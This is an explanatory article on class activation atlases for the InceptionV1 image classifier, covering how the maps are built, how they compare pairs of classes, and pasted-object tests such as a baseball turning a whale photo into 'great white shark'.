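# Class activation atlases: comparing how a vision network separates two classes

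## How an activation atlas is built

A class activation atlas is a map of the visual features that an image classifier uses as evidence for one class, such as "snorkel" or "great white shark". It belongs to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal *Distill*, introduced it as a filtered form of the activation atlas, a larger map that covers all the classes at once. Comparing two classes this way led to some odd discoveries, such as that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale can make the network classify the image as "great white shark".

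### The network and its activation vectors

The classifier is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions*, and it won the classification task in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The competition uses about a million of them for training, in 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 is old and small by current standards, but interpretability researchers often studied it because its neurons seemed unusually easy to connect with recognizable things.

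InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same set of detectors on every patch of the image. It does this in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Nine of the larger blocks are named mixed3a through mixed5b, and the atlas work treats each block as one layer. Mixed4c, about halfway through, has 512 detectors, or neurons, and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph yields 196 values for each neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a forerunner of the atlas article, pictures these values as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the neuron. The 512 values at one position form an activation vector, which records which features the network detected in that patch and how strongly.

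The next layer, mixed4d, has the same 14 by 14 grid, with 528 neurons. Mixed5b, the last of the nine, has a coarser 7 by 7 grid, with 1,024 neurons. After mixed5b, the network only averages over the positions and applies one linear layer, which gives each of the 1,000 classes a raw score called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

### From numbers to pictures

A list of 512 unitless numbers means little to a person. Feature visualization addresses this by making an image that produces a chosen activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and compute how each part of the image should change to make a given neuron fire more strongly. They change the image slightly in that way, then repeat the process for 2,560 steps.

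Without further constraints, the result is fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognizable. Two remedies help a good deal. Before every step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, so only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can build up. It also adjusts the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels, which reduces high-frequency noise.

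The pictures of single neurons showed that one neuron in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding a network. Combinations of neurons seem to be a better unit, but a layer with hundreds of neurons allows too many combinations for anyone to inspect. The atlas therefore includes only combinations that real photographs produce.

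### From a million photographs to one map

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network. From each image they kept one activation vector, taken at a random position away from the edges to avoid boundary effects. A random position can fall on grass or water as easily as on the labelled object, so the map also includes backgrounds. Although they used a million vectors, 100,000 were often enough.

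The choice of photographs matters more than their number. The atlas cannot show a feature the network has learned if none of the sampled photographs triggers it, and the mix of photographs also affects what the atlas does show. For example, the icons of people in the published atlas have a rather uniform skin colour, which the authors suspect reflects the training data.

The next job is to get from 512 dimensions down to two. For the full atlas the authors used UMAP, a method from McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, that works in two stages. First it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every vector and links the vector to each of them with a strength of

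$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d-\rho)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the neighbour and $\rho$ is the distance to the nearest one, so the nearest neighbour always gets the full strength of 1. The program picks a separate scale $\sigma$ for each vector so that the vector's $k$ strengths add up to $\log_2 k$. Links therefore fade quickly with distance in a crowded region and slowly in a sparse one. In the second stage, the program arranges the points on a plane as if linked points attracted each other and all other pairs repelled each other.

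*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook of runnable code released with the article, builds on Lucid, an earlier library for feature visualization. It makes a smaller atlas of mixed4c from 100,000 vectors, with 20 neighbours and a minimum spacing of 0.01 between points on the plane. The spacing mostly affects how the atlas looks. Fewer neighbours would bring out fine detail but break up the large picture, and more would do the reverse. The notebook uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so a faint patch of fur and a vivid one can end up side by side.

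The program then lays a grid over the plane, 20 by 20 in the notebook. For each cell containing more than ten vectors, it averages the original 512-number vectors and draws one small synthetic image, the icon, from that average. Since the 100,000 vectors are spread over at most 400 cells, each icon represents about 250 patches or more on average.

Averaging activation vectors over hundreds of photographs keeps what the patches have in common and cancels out the peculiarities of each photograph. Carter and colleagues compare the atlas to a histogram, which summarizes a million numbers that nobody could make sense of one at a time. They compare drawing all 512 neurons to listing the 26 letters, which are a basis for English but show much less about what English can express than a list of common words does. Andrej Karpathy had already made a global map in 2014 by arranging the photographs themselves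 according to a network's activations. His map shows which images the network represents as similar, but viewers have to guess why, whereas an icon in the atlas gives a picture of the shared feature.

### What the maps look like

One corner of the mixed4c atlas shows parts of animal heads (eyes, fur, noses) that are more typical of mammals in general than of any one species. The area below shows animals' backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gives way to sand, then beaches and open water. Other areas show text, people, and round fruit sorted roughly by colour.

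Maps of other layers show how such features develop. Carter (2019), in a Google blog post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, follows the class "cabbage" through three layers. At mixed3b the relevant icons are unspecific textures. At mixed4c they are clearly leaves, though they could belong to any plant, and at mixed5b the leaves curl into balls. Features also merge between layers. Sand and water are separate at mixed4c, where both are evidence for the class "sandbar", and a single icon combines them at mixed5b. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies the same method to a different kind of network, a transformer trained on tissue images.

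Readers have to compare layers by eye because similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases of two layers. Atlases of two networks are misaligned in the same way, and Carter and colleagues concede that it is hard to learn anything from atlases of two slightly different models. This seriously limits their use for studying what a change in training did. Comparing two classes within one layer of one network avoids this misalignment.

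### The grid and the icons

The grid's cell size is somewhat arbitrary, like the bin width in a histogram. If a cell is too large, averaging can hide an important feature. The published atlas partly addresses this by redrawing the icons on a finer grid as the viewer zooms in.

The authors group activation vectors by dividing the flattened map into a grid. They also tried clustering the vectors with k-means, a spherical variant of it, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. K-means puts its averages close to where the vectors bunch together, which a grid doesn't guarantee. They went back to the grid because the icons from the clusters looked worse to them and were harder to interpret, and because the grid made zooming possible. They call their judgement of the icons subjective, and they leave open the trade-off between the two methods. The criterion is slightly worrying, since an icon can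 be easy to read without being faithful to the vectors behind it.

The icon itself is a feature visualization with a whole vector as its target. Call the cell's average vector $v$, and let $h$ be the vector that the growing image produces at one position. The usual goal would be to make the dot product $h \cdot v$ as large as possible. But a dot product rewards length as well as direction, so an image can score well by exciting some neurons enormously while pointing well away from $v$. The atlas objective therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

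$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

The power $n$ sets how much the angle counts, and the notebook uses 4. Suppose an image produces a vector 60 degrees off target, where the cosine is 0.5. Under the plain dot product, it must be twice as long as a perfectly aligned vector to get the same score. With $n = 4$, it must be 32 times as long. Cosine similarity alone would have the opposite problem because it ignores length, so an image that barely excites the neurons could still score well. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) makes this point and uses the same objective, with the same power, to find out which pairs of features InceptionV1 can detect together.

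The notebook also "whitens" the target. Some combinations of neurons fire together in many images, which stretches the space of activations in a few directions. The program measures how the neurons vary together across the whole sample, inverts the resulting matrix, and multiplies $v$ by it. This shrinks common combinations and enlarges rare ones, so the icon exaggerates whatever is distinctive about its cell's average vector. That suits a search for unusual features, but it is a reason not to read an icon as a typical patch. Carter and colleagues found that whitening improves the pictures, but say they don't fully understand why.

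### What a flat map loses

Positions on an atlas need even more caution. The two axes have no meaning. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP prioritizes local distances over long ones and can find structure in pure noise. Its random steps also make every run produce a different result, but they found it more stable than t-SNE, an older layout method, when they mapped subsamples of a large set of cell measurements. Carter and colleagues consider both methods reasonable but warn that the atlas can be very sensitive to the settings of either. They switched to t-SNE for the class atlases, where it generally gave better results.

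Later work strengthens these warnings. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters in some datasets change between runs, while in others the same picture returns every time because the method is fitting noise, so repeating the run is not a sufficient check. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but that disturbing the data affected both. A tight, isolated cluster of icons is therefore weak evidence that the network has a separate category there. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers including one of UMAP's inventors, defends such maps as a source of hypotheses that need separate testing. The atlas authors did much the same when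 they formed a guess from an odd icon and tested it by altering photographs.

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, objected to averaging vectors that share a cell on a two-dimensional plane, because those vectors may not be neighbours in the original space. They instead built a graph from 300,000 vectors, taken from 300 images per class. They sorted the vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges, then clustered the vectors within each range in the original space. Each cluster is a node with its own icon, and a line joins two nodes when their clusters share vectors.

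At mixed4c, the team found a node of 381 vectors that splits into two branches. Its leading classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Icons along one branch resemble animal legs, and icons along the other resemble faces. The mixture of classes at the fork makes some sense, since the rugby and elephant pictures contain both legs and faces. When the team marked the vectors of the two branches on UMAP and t-SNE layouts of the same data, the points were scattered across both layouts. To check that the fork was real, they compared its vectors with about 86,000 others from the same region of the space, and the two groups separated. At mixed4d, six clusters form a loop through the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes.

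The graphs have weaknesses too. Rathore and colleagues had not established how much the results depend on which images are sampled, and they admit that a user could adjust the settings until the expected picture appears. Their method also sorts vectors by length, which the atlas notebook's cosine distance ignores, so a graph and an atlas could disagree without either being wrong. Still, the leg and face branches suggest that two icons at opposite ends of an atlas may stand for features that are closely related inside the network.

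## Filtering the atlas by class: fireboat and streetcar

An icon shows what a group of activation vectors has in common, but not which classes those vectors are evidence for. To compare two classes within one layer, Carter and colleagues used an attribution for each vector and class, which estimates how much the vector raises or lowers the class's logit.

### Computing an attribution

Let $h_{x,y}$ be the activation vector at one position in a photograph. Its attribution to class $c$ is

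$$a_c(h_{x,y}) = h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} \text{logit}_c$$

The gradient, $\nabla$, has one entry per neuron, which gives the rate at which the logit rises as that neuron's activation increases. The dot product multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the results. The formula comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which considers no attribution method clearly right. It uses a simple one and notes that almost any other could take its place.

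An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, which respond to windows, water and rails, and that one patch produces the vector (4, 1, 1). Let the gradient be (0.5, 1, −0.5) for "fireboat" and (1, −1.5, 1) for "streetcar". The two attributions are then

$$a_{\text{fireboat}} = 4(0.5) + 1(1) + 1(-0.5) = 2.5$$

$$a_{\text{streetcar}} = 4(1) + 1(-1.5) + 1(1) = 3.5$$

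The patch is evidence for both classes, and somewhat stronger evidence for "streetcar". The window neuron contributes most of both totals. The water neuron raises the total for one class and lowers it for the other, which the totals alone don't show.

### Why the last layer is exact

At mixed5b the formula involves no approximation, because only averaging and one linear layer follow. The dropout step that Szegedy and colleagues put between the two matters only in training. With 49 positions, the logit is

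$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} w_c \cdot h_{x,y}$$

where $w_c$ holds the learned weights of class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient at every position is simply $w_c/49$, whatever the photograph. The 49 attributions therefore add up to the logit, apart from the constant, and removing one vector lowers the logit by exactly its attribution.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, traces a large family of heatmap methods back to the same arrangement of average pooling and class weights. Those methods overlay the result on the photograph to show where the evidence was, whereas an atlas attaches it to an icon, which gives some idea of what the evidence was.

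### Why earlier layers are approximate

Mixed4e, a max-pooling step, mixed5a and mixed5b lie between mixed4d and the logits. The convolutions in these blocks use rectified units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A small enough change to a vector doesn't alter which units are active or which values pass through pooling, so the gradient predicts its effect correctly. Removing the whole vector may alter many of these, and then the prediction can be badly wrong.

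The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) illustrates the problem with the function $\min(x, 5)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 8 raises the function from 0 to 5. But the function is flat at 8, so its gradient is zero, and an attribution based on it is zero too.

The post's main example is a photograph of a fireboat, a vessel for fighting fires on ships and shorelines. An Inception network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying the pixels by their gradients and summing the results accounted for only 0.000046 of that, and the method highlighted an apparently irrelevant area below a bridge. When the researchers gradually darkened the photograph, the probability hardly changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over copies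 of the photograph that range from black to full brightness. In the dark copies, where the probability was still rising with brightness, the most important pixels belonged to the boat and its spout of water.

The atlas is probably less prone to this failure because it uses logits, which have no ceiling at 1, and starts from a hidden layer much closer to the output than the pixels are. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input. But this report is based on experience, without measurements, so a small difference between two attributions at mixed4d deserves little weight.

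Max pooling also makes the gradient noisy, because it passes the gradient only to the strongest input in each neighbourhood. Carter and colleagues instead divide the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations. This makes the maps smoother, but the result is no longer the true gradient.

At mixed4d the gradient also depends on the rest of the photograph, so the same window may have a different attribution beside a harbour than beside a road. A cell's attribution is therefore the mean of the attributions of all its vectors, each computed in its own photograph. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* uses the same rule for its tissue atlases. The cell's icon, however, is made from the mean of the vectors. This makes no difference at mixed5b, where the mean of the attributions equals the attribution of the mean vector. At mixed4d the two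 can differ, and the icon may then be a poor guide to why the cell's attribution is high.

In the earliest layers, the average attributions are tiny and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for any class.

### Fireboat at two layers

To see how InceptionV1 recognizes a fireboat, Carter and colleagues started with the full atlas of layer mixed5b and made icons more opaque the higher their attribution to "fireboat". They made icons with little or negative attribution completely transparent. They expected the features in this layer to line up with the final classes because it is so close to the output.

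The same procedure at mixed4d gave a very different pattern. Several separate regions of the atlas stayed visible. The authors summarize them as "Windows + crane + water" and suggest that later layers assemble a fireboat from these parts.

The suggestion is plausible, but the plus signs are an interpretation. The map shows that windows, cranes and water each tend to raise the "fireboat" logit. It doesn't show whether the network needs them together, or whether windows raise the logit more near water. The paper acknowledges that an atlas can't show many of the connections between its regions. The sampling also makes the question harder to answer, because only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand comes from the "fireboat" class. Most of the window patches must therefore come from pictures of other things, and their average attribution mainly reflects how windows affect the "fireboat"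 logit in those pictures.

### The comparison with streetcar

The window region had a strong attribution to "fireboat" and an even stronger one to "streetcar". The authors therefore faded the mixed4d atlas again, this time by attribution to "streetcar", and compared four regions across the two maps. Three were the window, crane and water regions from the fireboat map, and the fourth stood out for "streetcar".

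Windows are common to both classes, so they help little in choosing between them. The authors conclude that buildings and water in the background easily distinguish the two, and a couple of example photographs fit this. If so, much of the difference between the classes is the setting, which would be a weakness for a photograph of a streetcar on a waterfront.

Later work on other networks also linked water to the label "fireboat". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all the ImageNet classes for misleading cues, things that often accompany an object and can trigger its label when the object is absent. They found that the water jet is such a cue for "fireboat". They collected 75 photographs that contain a water jet but no fireboat, keeping only those that at least two of four networks labelled "fireboat", so the collection shows that the mistake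 happens but not how often. They also report that many photographs from the class "fountain" are labelled "fireboat" because water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats.

The result shows a limit of comparing classes in pairs, although none of the four networks was InceptionV1 and a jet of water is not the same as a harbour in the background. Comparing "fireboat" with "streetcar" brings out water in general, because streetcars have so little of it around them. Comparing "fireboat" with "fountain" would have been a better test of whether the network relies on the jet.

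A map that separates boats from streetcars is unlikely to reveal how other boats affect a model's accuracy on fireboats. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for misleading cues in five models that handle both images and text, choosing from candidates that GPT-4 proposed. In four of the models, the cue with the largest effect on accuracy for "fireboat" was a tugboat, with gaps of about 25 to 46 percentage points.

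### What the selection leaves out

Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the regions for brevity. They don't rank regions by how much each separates the two classes, so a larger difference could lie elsewhere on the map. They may also have passed over regions that don't look like anything recognizable, since windows and water are more compelling examples than a texture with no name. Readers can partly check this in the interactive atlas on Distill, where they can choose a class and refine the grid from 20 by 20 up to 320 by 320 cells.

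The authors also ignored negative attributions in this comparison, and that may matter more. A transparent icon can mean that a feature has no effect on a class or that it is strong evidence against it. When a network chooses between two classes, evidence against one is as useful as evidence for the other, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

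$$\frac{p_{\text{fireboat}}}{p_{\text{streetcar}}} = e^{\,\text{logit}_{\text{fireboat}} - \text{logit}_{\text{streetcar}}}$$

With the invented gradients from before, a patch of pure water with the vector (0, 2, 0) has an attribution of 2 to "fireboat" and −3 to "streetcar". If these numbers were exact, the patch would multiply the odds of "fireboat" over "streetcar" by $e^5$, or about 148. The faded maps would show only the 2, which on its own multiplies the odds by about 7. Someone reading them would conclude that water helps "fireboat" a little and miss that it counts more strongly against "streetcar".

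When Neuhaus and colleagues correct a network that relies on a misleading cue, they remove the cue's positive contributions to the logit but leave the negative ones, because they think the negative ones mean something different. This is some reason to show positive and negative contributions separately, as Distill's interactive atlas does with one setting for positive influence and another for negative.

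### From a faded atlas to a class activation atlas

The fireboat and streetcar maps are two views of one full atlas, not yet class activation atlases. Every icon keeps its place and only its opacity changes, so the maps are easy to compare. The window region, for example, is in the same spot on both. But the icons that matter for a class may be few and scattered, and each one is an average of all the vectors in its cell, including those that don't contribute to the class.

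A class activation atlas goes further and keeps only the vectors that count as evidence for the chosen class. The program lays these out again on a new plane and draws new icons for them. The authors suspect that t-SNE suits this layout better than UMAP because the selected data are much sparser. The new map gives all its space to one class, but positions are no longer shared between classes, so a region on the "fireboat" atlas has no counterpart at the same place on the "streetcar" atlas.

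The Google blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows several of these maps. The "red fox" map has pointed ears and white snouts framed by red fur, along with woods and snow. The "ibex" map has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The "artichoke" map includes purple flowers, presumably because artichoke plants bloom.

### Two ways to choose the vectors

The contents of such a map depend heavily on the rule for counting a vector as evidence. Carter and colleagues describe two filters, using the class "snorkel" as an example.

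Filtering by rank keeps a vector if its strongest attribution, out of all 1,000 classes, is to "snorkel". The resulting atlas shows ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. A vector with only a small attribution to "snorkel" still passes if its attributions to all other classes are smaller, so the atlas can include faint background features.

Filtering by magnitude keeps the vectors with a large attribution to "snorkel", even if their attribution to another class is larger. These can include vectors from patches of fish, which often appear with snorkelers and can raise the "snorkel" logit considerably even if they are better evidence for another class. The invented numbers below use a magnitude cutoff of 1 and show how the filters can give different results.

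| Patch | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Rank filter | Magnitude filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 3.0 | 1.5 | keeps | keeps |
| Plain blue water | 0.3 | 0.2 | keeps | drops |
| Fish | 1.4 | 4.0 | drops | keeps |

The rank filter assigns each vector to a single class, so, barring ties, atlases made with it for two different classes have no vectors in common. It is therefore poorly suited to finding features that two classes share. Applied to "fireboat" at mixed4d, it would probably discard most of the window region, because windows are stronger evidence for "streetcar".

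A rank filter also depends on which classes ImageNet includes. Very few of them are kinds of people, so on the full atlas of mixed4c the icons of people are attributed to things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Patches of open water are often attributed to sea animals even though no animal is visible. A rank filter would therefore put some faces on the "flute" atlas and some empty sea on the "starfish" atlas.

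The magnitude filter avoids this forced choice, but it needs a cutoff, and a low one would let in many weakly related features. The two filters can also be combined. The paper's comparisons of similar classes, starting with "snorkel" and "scuba diver", use magnitude alone because it showed enough variety.

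## Snorkel and scuba diver, whale and shark, pan and wok: the pasted patches

Carter and colleagues found it hard to take in all the differences between "snorkel" and "scuba diver" from two separate class activation atlases, so they combined them into one plot. They did the same for "grey whale" and "great white shark", and for "frying pan" and "wok". In each comparison, an icon on the plot suggested an object that might change the network's answer, so they pasted that object into a photograph to test whether it did.

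### The two-class plot

An icon's horizontal position on the plot is the difference between its attributions to the two classes. Icons that favour "snorkel" are on the left and those that favour "scuba diver" are on the right. This difference is meaningful because of how the network turns logits into probabilities. t-SNE sets the vertical position so that icons with similar activations end up at similar heights, but the height itself has no meaning, as on any atlas.

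That final step, called softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all 1,000 classes:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_c}}{\sum_k e^{\text{logit}_k}}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels from a ratio of two probabilities, such as the one for "fireboat" and "streetcar". Taking the logarithm then gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{scuba}}}{p_{\text{snorkel}}} = \text{logit}_{\text{scuba}} - \text{logit}_{\text{snorkel}}$$

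The left side is the log-odds of "scuba diver" over "snorkel". An attribution is a dot product with a gradient, so subtracting one attribution from another gives the attribution to the difference between the logits:

$$a_{\text{scuba}}(h) - a_{\text{snorkel}}(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h\left(\text{logit}_{\text{scuba}} - \text{logit}_{\text{snorkel}}\right)$$

An icon's horizontal position therefore estimates how far its feature moves the network from one class towards the other. A difference of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and a difference of 2.3 multiplies them by ten.

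Strong evidence for both classes lies near the centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diving mask has an attribution of 3.0 to "snorkel" and 2.8 to "scuba diver". It lies only 0.2 left of the centre and changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2. A breathing tube with attributions of 1.2 and −0.3 lies 1.5 left of the centre and changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5, although its attribution to "snorkel" is much smaller. The −0.3 is included here, whereas the faded maps of "fireboat" and "streetcar" hid all negative attributions.

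The same scale gives a rough idea of how large an effect a pasted object must have. If the network assigns a photograph a probability of 90% for "snorkel" and 5% for "scuba diver", the odds are 18 to 1, and the object must shift the log-odds by about 2.9 to make the two classes equally likely.

The plot can't predict that shift exactly, but it is more reliable for the direction than for the size. Each attribution belongs to a vector at one position, but a pasted object changes the vectors at many positions and covers up whatever was there before. In layers before mixed5b, the attributions are also approximations that assume small changes, and pasting a locomotive into the corner of a diving photograph is a large change.

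### A locomotive among the divers

Carter and colleagues saw bird-like creatures and clear tubes on the left of the first plot, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the right. The Verge's *A new tool from Google and OpenAI lets us better see through...* also describes the patterns of brightly coloured fish at the top and what look like face masks at the bottom.

The metallic icon had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Filtering by magnitude kept it, though the rank filter would probably have removed it.

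Carter told The Verge that the team pasted a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeler to see whether the network would classify it as a scuba diver, and it did. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making*, "scuba diver" was still among the top five classes when the locomotive was nearly half the size of the photograph. The *Distill* article gives the original photograph's label as "snorkel", although VentureBeat describes it as a picture of a scuba diver, which would make that ranking unremarkable.

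Carter and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between the curved metal of a locomotive and a diver's air tank. Scuba divers carry tanks and snorkelers don't, so a detector for shiny metal cylinders helps separate the two classes, even if it mainly serves another class. They call detectors like this, which respond to very different things that look alike, "multi-use" features.

The pasted locomotive shows that a locomotive can count in favour of "scuba diver", which supports half of this explanation. It doesn't show that air tanks excite the same detector. That claim is based on how the icon looks and what divers usually carry, though it is hard to think of a better explanation for the locomotive's effect.

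The animals on the plot probably work differently. Carter told The Verge that turtles, which swim in deep water, were on the scuba side, while birds were on the snorkel side. He considered this a sort of deeper understanding of the world that the network had picked up without being told to. A less generous description is that the network learned which animals tend to appear in photographs with each kind of diver. Both descriptions fit the plot, and the animals may well be a useful cue in ordinary holiday photographs.

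### Baseball stitching and shark teeth

The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" shows an icon that could be either a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth or the red stitching on a baseball. A similar icon appears on the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", beside the water and triangular fins that Carter's Google blog post describes as expected. The classes attributed to that icon include many kinds of balls, with "baseball" ranked highest.

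An icon resembling both a baseball and a shark is informative at mixed5b because no later layer remains that could separate the two. But a cell that happened to contain patches of both could also produce such an icon. Pasting a real baseball into an image tests whether the ball alone shifts the classification toward shark.

The photograph, labeled "grey whale" in ImageNet, showed a fin cutting through the water. MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball*, a copy of a WIRED article, describes a baseball the size of a postage stamp pasted into one corner. The small ball changed the top class to "great white shark", and enlarging it changed the top class to "baseball".

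A baseball changes the network's prediction to "shark" before changing it to "baseball", even though the feature is stronger evidence for "baseball". This is probably because, in a picture of a fin at sea, "great white shark" already scores close to "grey whale", while "baseball" scores far lower. In an invented example, the logits start at 10 for "grey whale", 9 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball", and each unit of baseball changes them by −1, +1 and +4, respectively. The probabilities below ignore the other 997 classes.

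| Units of baseball | "Grey whale" logit | "Great white shark" logit | "Baseball" logit | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | "grey whale", 73% |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 | "great white shark", 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 8 | "great white shark", 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 16 | "baseball", 95% |

The score for "baseball" rises four times as fast as the score for "great white shark", but it starts much lower and only passes it after 3 units. Until then, the ball mostly pushes the classification toward "great white shark".

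The trick would fail on a photograph that was less ambiguous to the network. If "grey whale" started at 16 instead of 10, "baseball" would overtake it at 3.2 units, when "great white shark" was still behind both, and the answer would go directly from whale to baseball. The two-class plot doesn't show this, because the log-odds between two classes don't depend on any third class. An icon's position far to the right means only that the shark will gain on the whale. The icon's strongest attribution is to "baseball", which suggests that another class may eventually win.

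Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, suggest a more general reason why a large object can determine the label. An image may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier has to learn to pick out the most "salient" object. A baseball that fills much of the picture is a reasonable candidate. On that view, "baseball" is hardly a mistake, and the interesting error is the network's answer of "shark" when the ball is small.

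### Noodles and woks

The plot for "frying pan" and "wok" mostly shows sensible differences. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a post by two of the article's authors, describes the frying pans as more squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. Something like noodles also appears on the wok side, with a strong attribution to "carbonara".

When Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, the score for "frying pan" fell less than the scores for the original classes had fallen with the earlier patches. They had some reason to expect this, because the noodle icons lay nearer the centre of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller. One photograph is weak evidence that the horizontal axis measures strength, but the result agrees with the derivation.

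The noodles also seem to involve a different kind of error. A baseball counts towards "great white shark" because part of it looks like part of a shark, even if the two never appear in the same photograph. Noodles don't look like any part of a wok. The network may correctly recognize them as noodles and go wrong only in treating them as evidence about the pan underneath. The authors suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans, though they don't report having counted.

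The distinction matters for fixing the network. If the explanation for the noodles is right, adding photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken the link. Photographs of baseballs and sharks together would be strange to collect, and the network has already been trained on plenty of each separately. It would need training that leads it to develop features that tell stitching from teeth, for example on pictures in which that difference decides the label.

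OpenAI found the noodle case particularly interesting because the cue is correlated with the right answer without causing it, which resembles the way a model can acquire a social bias. The mechanisms do seem similar. The noodles are closer to the failures people worry about in deployed systems, though a baseball mistaken for a shark's mouth is a more striking demonstration.

### The test on 1,000 photographs

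Because a single photograph chosen by the researchers is weak evidence, Carter and colleagues prepared sets of ten sample patches, each including the patch they had already tried, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class in question. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised the rate to about 1 in 2.

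OpenAI reports that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some patches based on overloaded feature detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time. It doesn't give the patch size for these figures or say whether they use the best placement. The noodles therefore did slightly better than the average patch if 45% is the ordinary rate, but slightly worse if it is the rate at the best corner and size.

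Any object pasted over a whale hides part of the whale, so the network might change its answer because it has lost evidence for "grey whale", not because it has gained evidence for "great white shark". To test for this, the researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which covers part of the photograph without showing an object. If a baseball changes more answers than noise does, covering alone can't explain the difference. The comparison also allows for photographs that the network would have labelled as the target anyway, since those should appear in both counts.

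However, noise is a rather weak control for testing why the patches work. It can show that a baseball does more than cover part of the image, but not that it does more than a tennis ball, a plate or any other vivid object would. Perhaps many objects with a sharp outline would push the classification from whale towards shark. A plain white ball would better test whether the stitching matters, and an object matching an icon from the centre of the plot would test whether horizontal position predicts a patch's effect. Without such controls, the evidence that the chosen patches work is stronger than the evidence for why they work.

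Choosing the best placement also makes the higher rate harder to interpret, because the patch gets four chances to succeed. A fair comparison would give the noise patch the same choice. Even so, the gain is surprisingly small. If each corner had an independent 40% chance, at least one would succeed in about 87% of photographs. The actual rate of about 50% suggests that some photographs are easy to flip almost wherever the patch goes, while others are hard to flip with it in any corner. This would fit the idea that the network's initial lead for the original class matters a great deal.

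Someone who can run the network repeatedly can try the patch in every corner and keep the position that works, so 1 in 2 is a realistic success rate for them. If they have to choose a patch and a position in advance, they should expect a rate nearer 2 in 5.

The test also used photographs from the training set. The network had trained on these images with their correct labels, so it may be more confident about them than about new ones, and new photographs might be easier to flip. But the atlas came from training images too, and some of the associations it shows may be less useful for other photographs. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

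### Patches made by optimization

Pasting an everyday object is not the most effective way to fool a classifier. Carter and colleagues say that adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes for the purpose, are far more effective and work much more reliably. Brown and colleagues made theirs by solving

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

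Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the photograph $x$ at location $l$, after a random change $t$ such as rotation or resizing, and $\hat{y}$ is the class the attacker wants. The program adjusts the patch's pixels until the probability of that class is high on average over many photographs, locations and changes. A patch that works on only one background scores badly, so the final patch tends to work on nearly any background.

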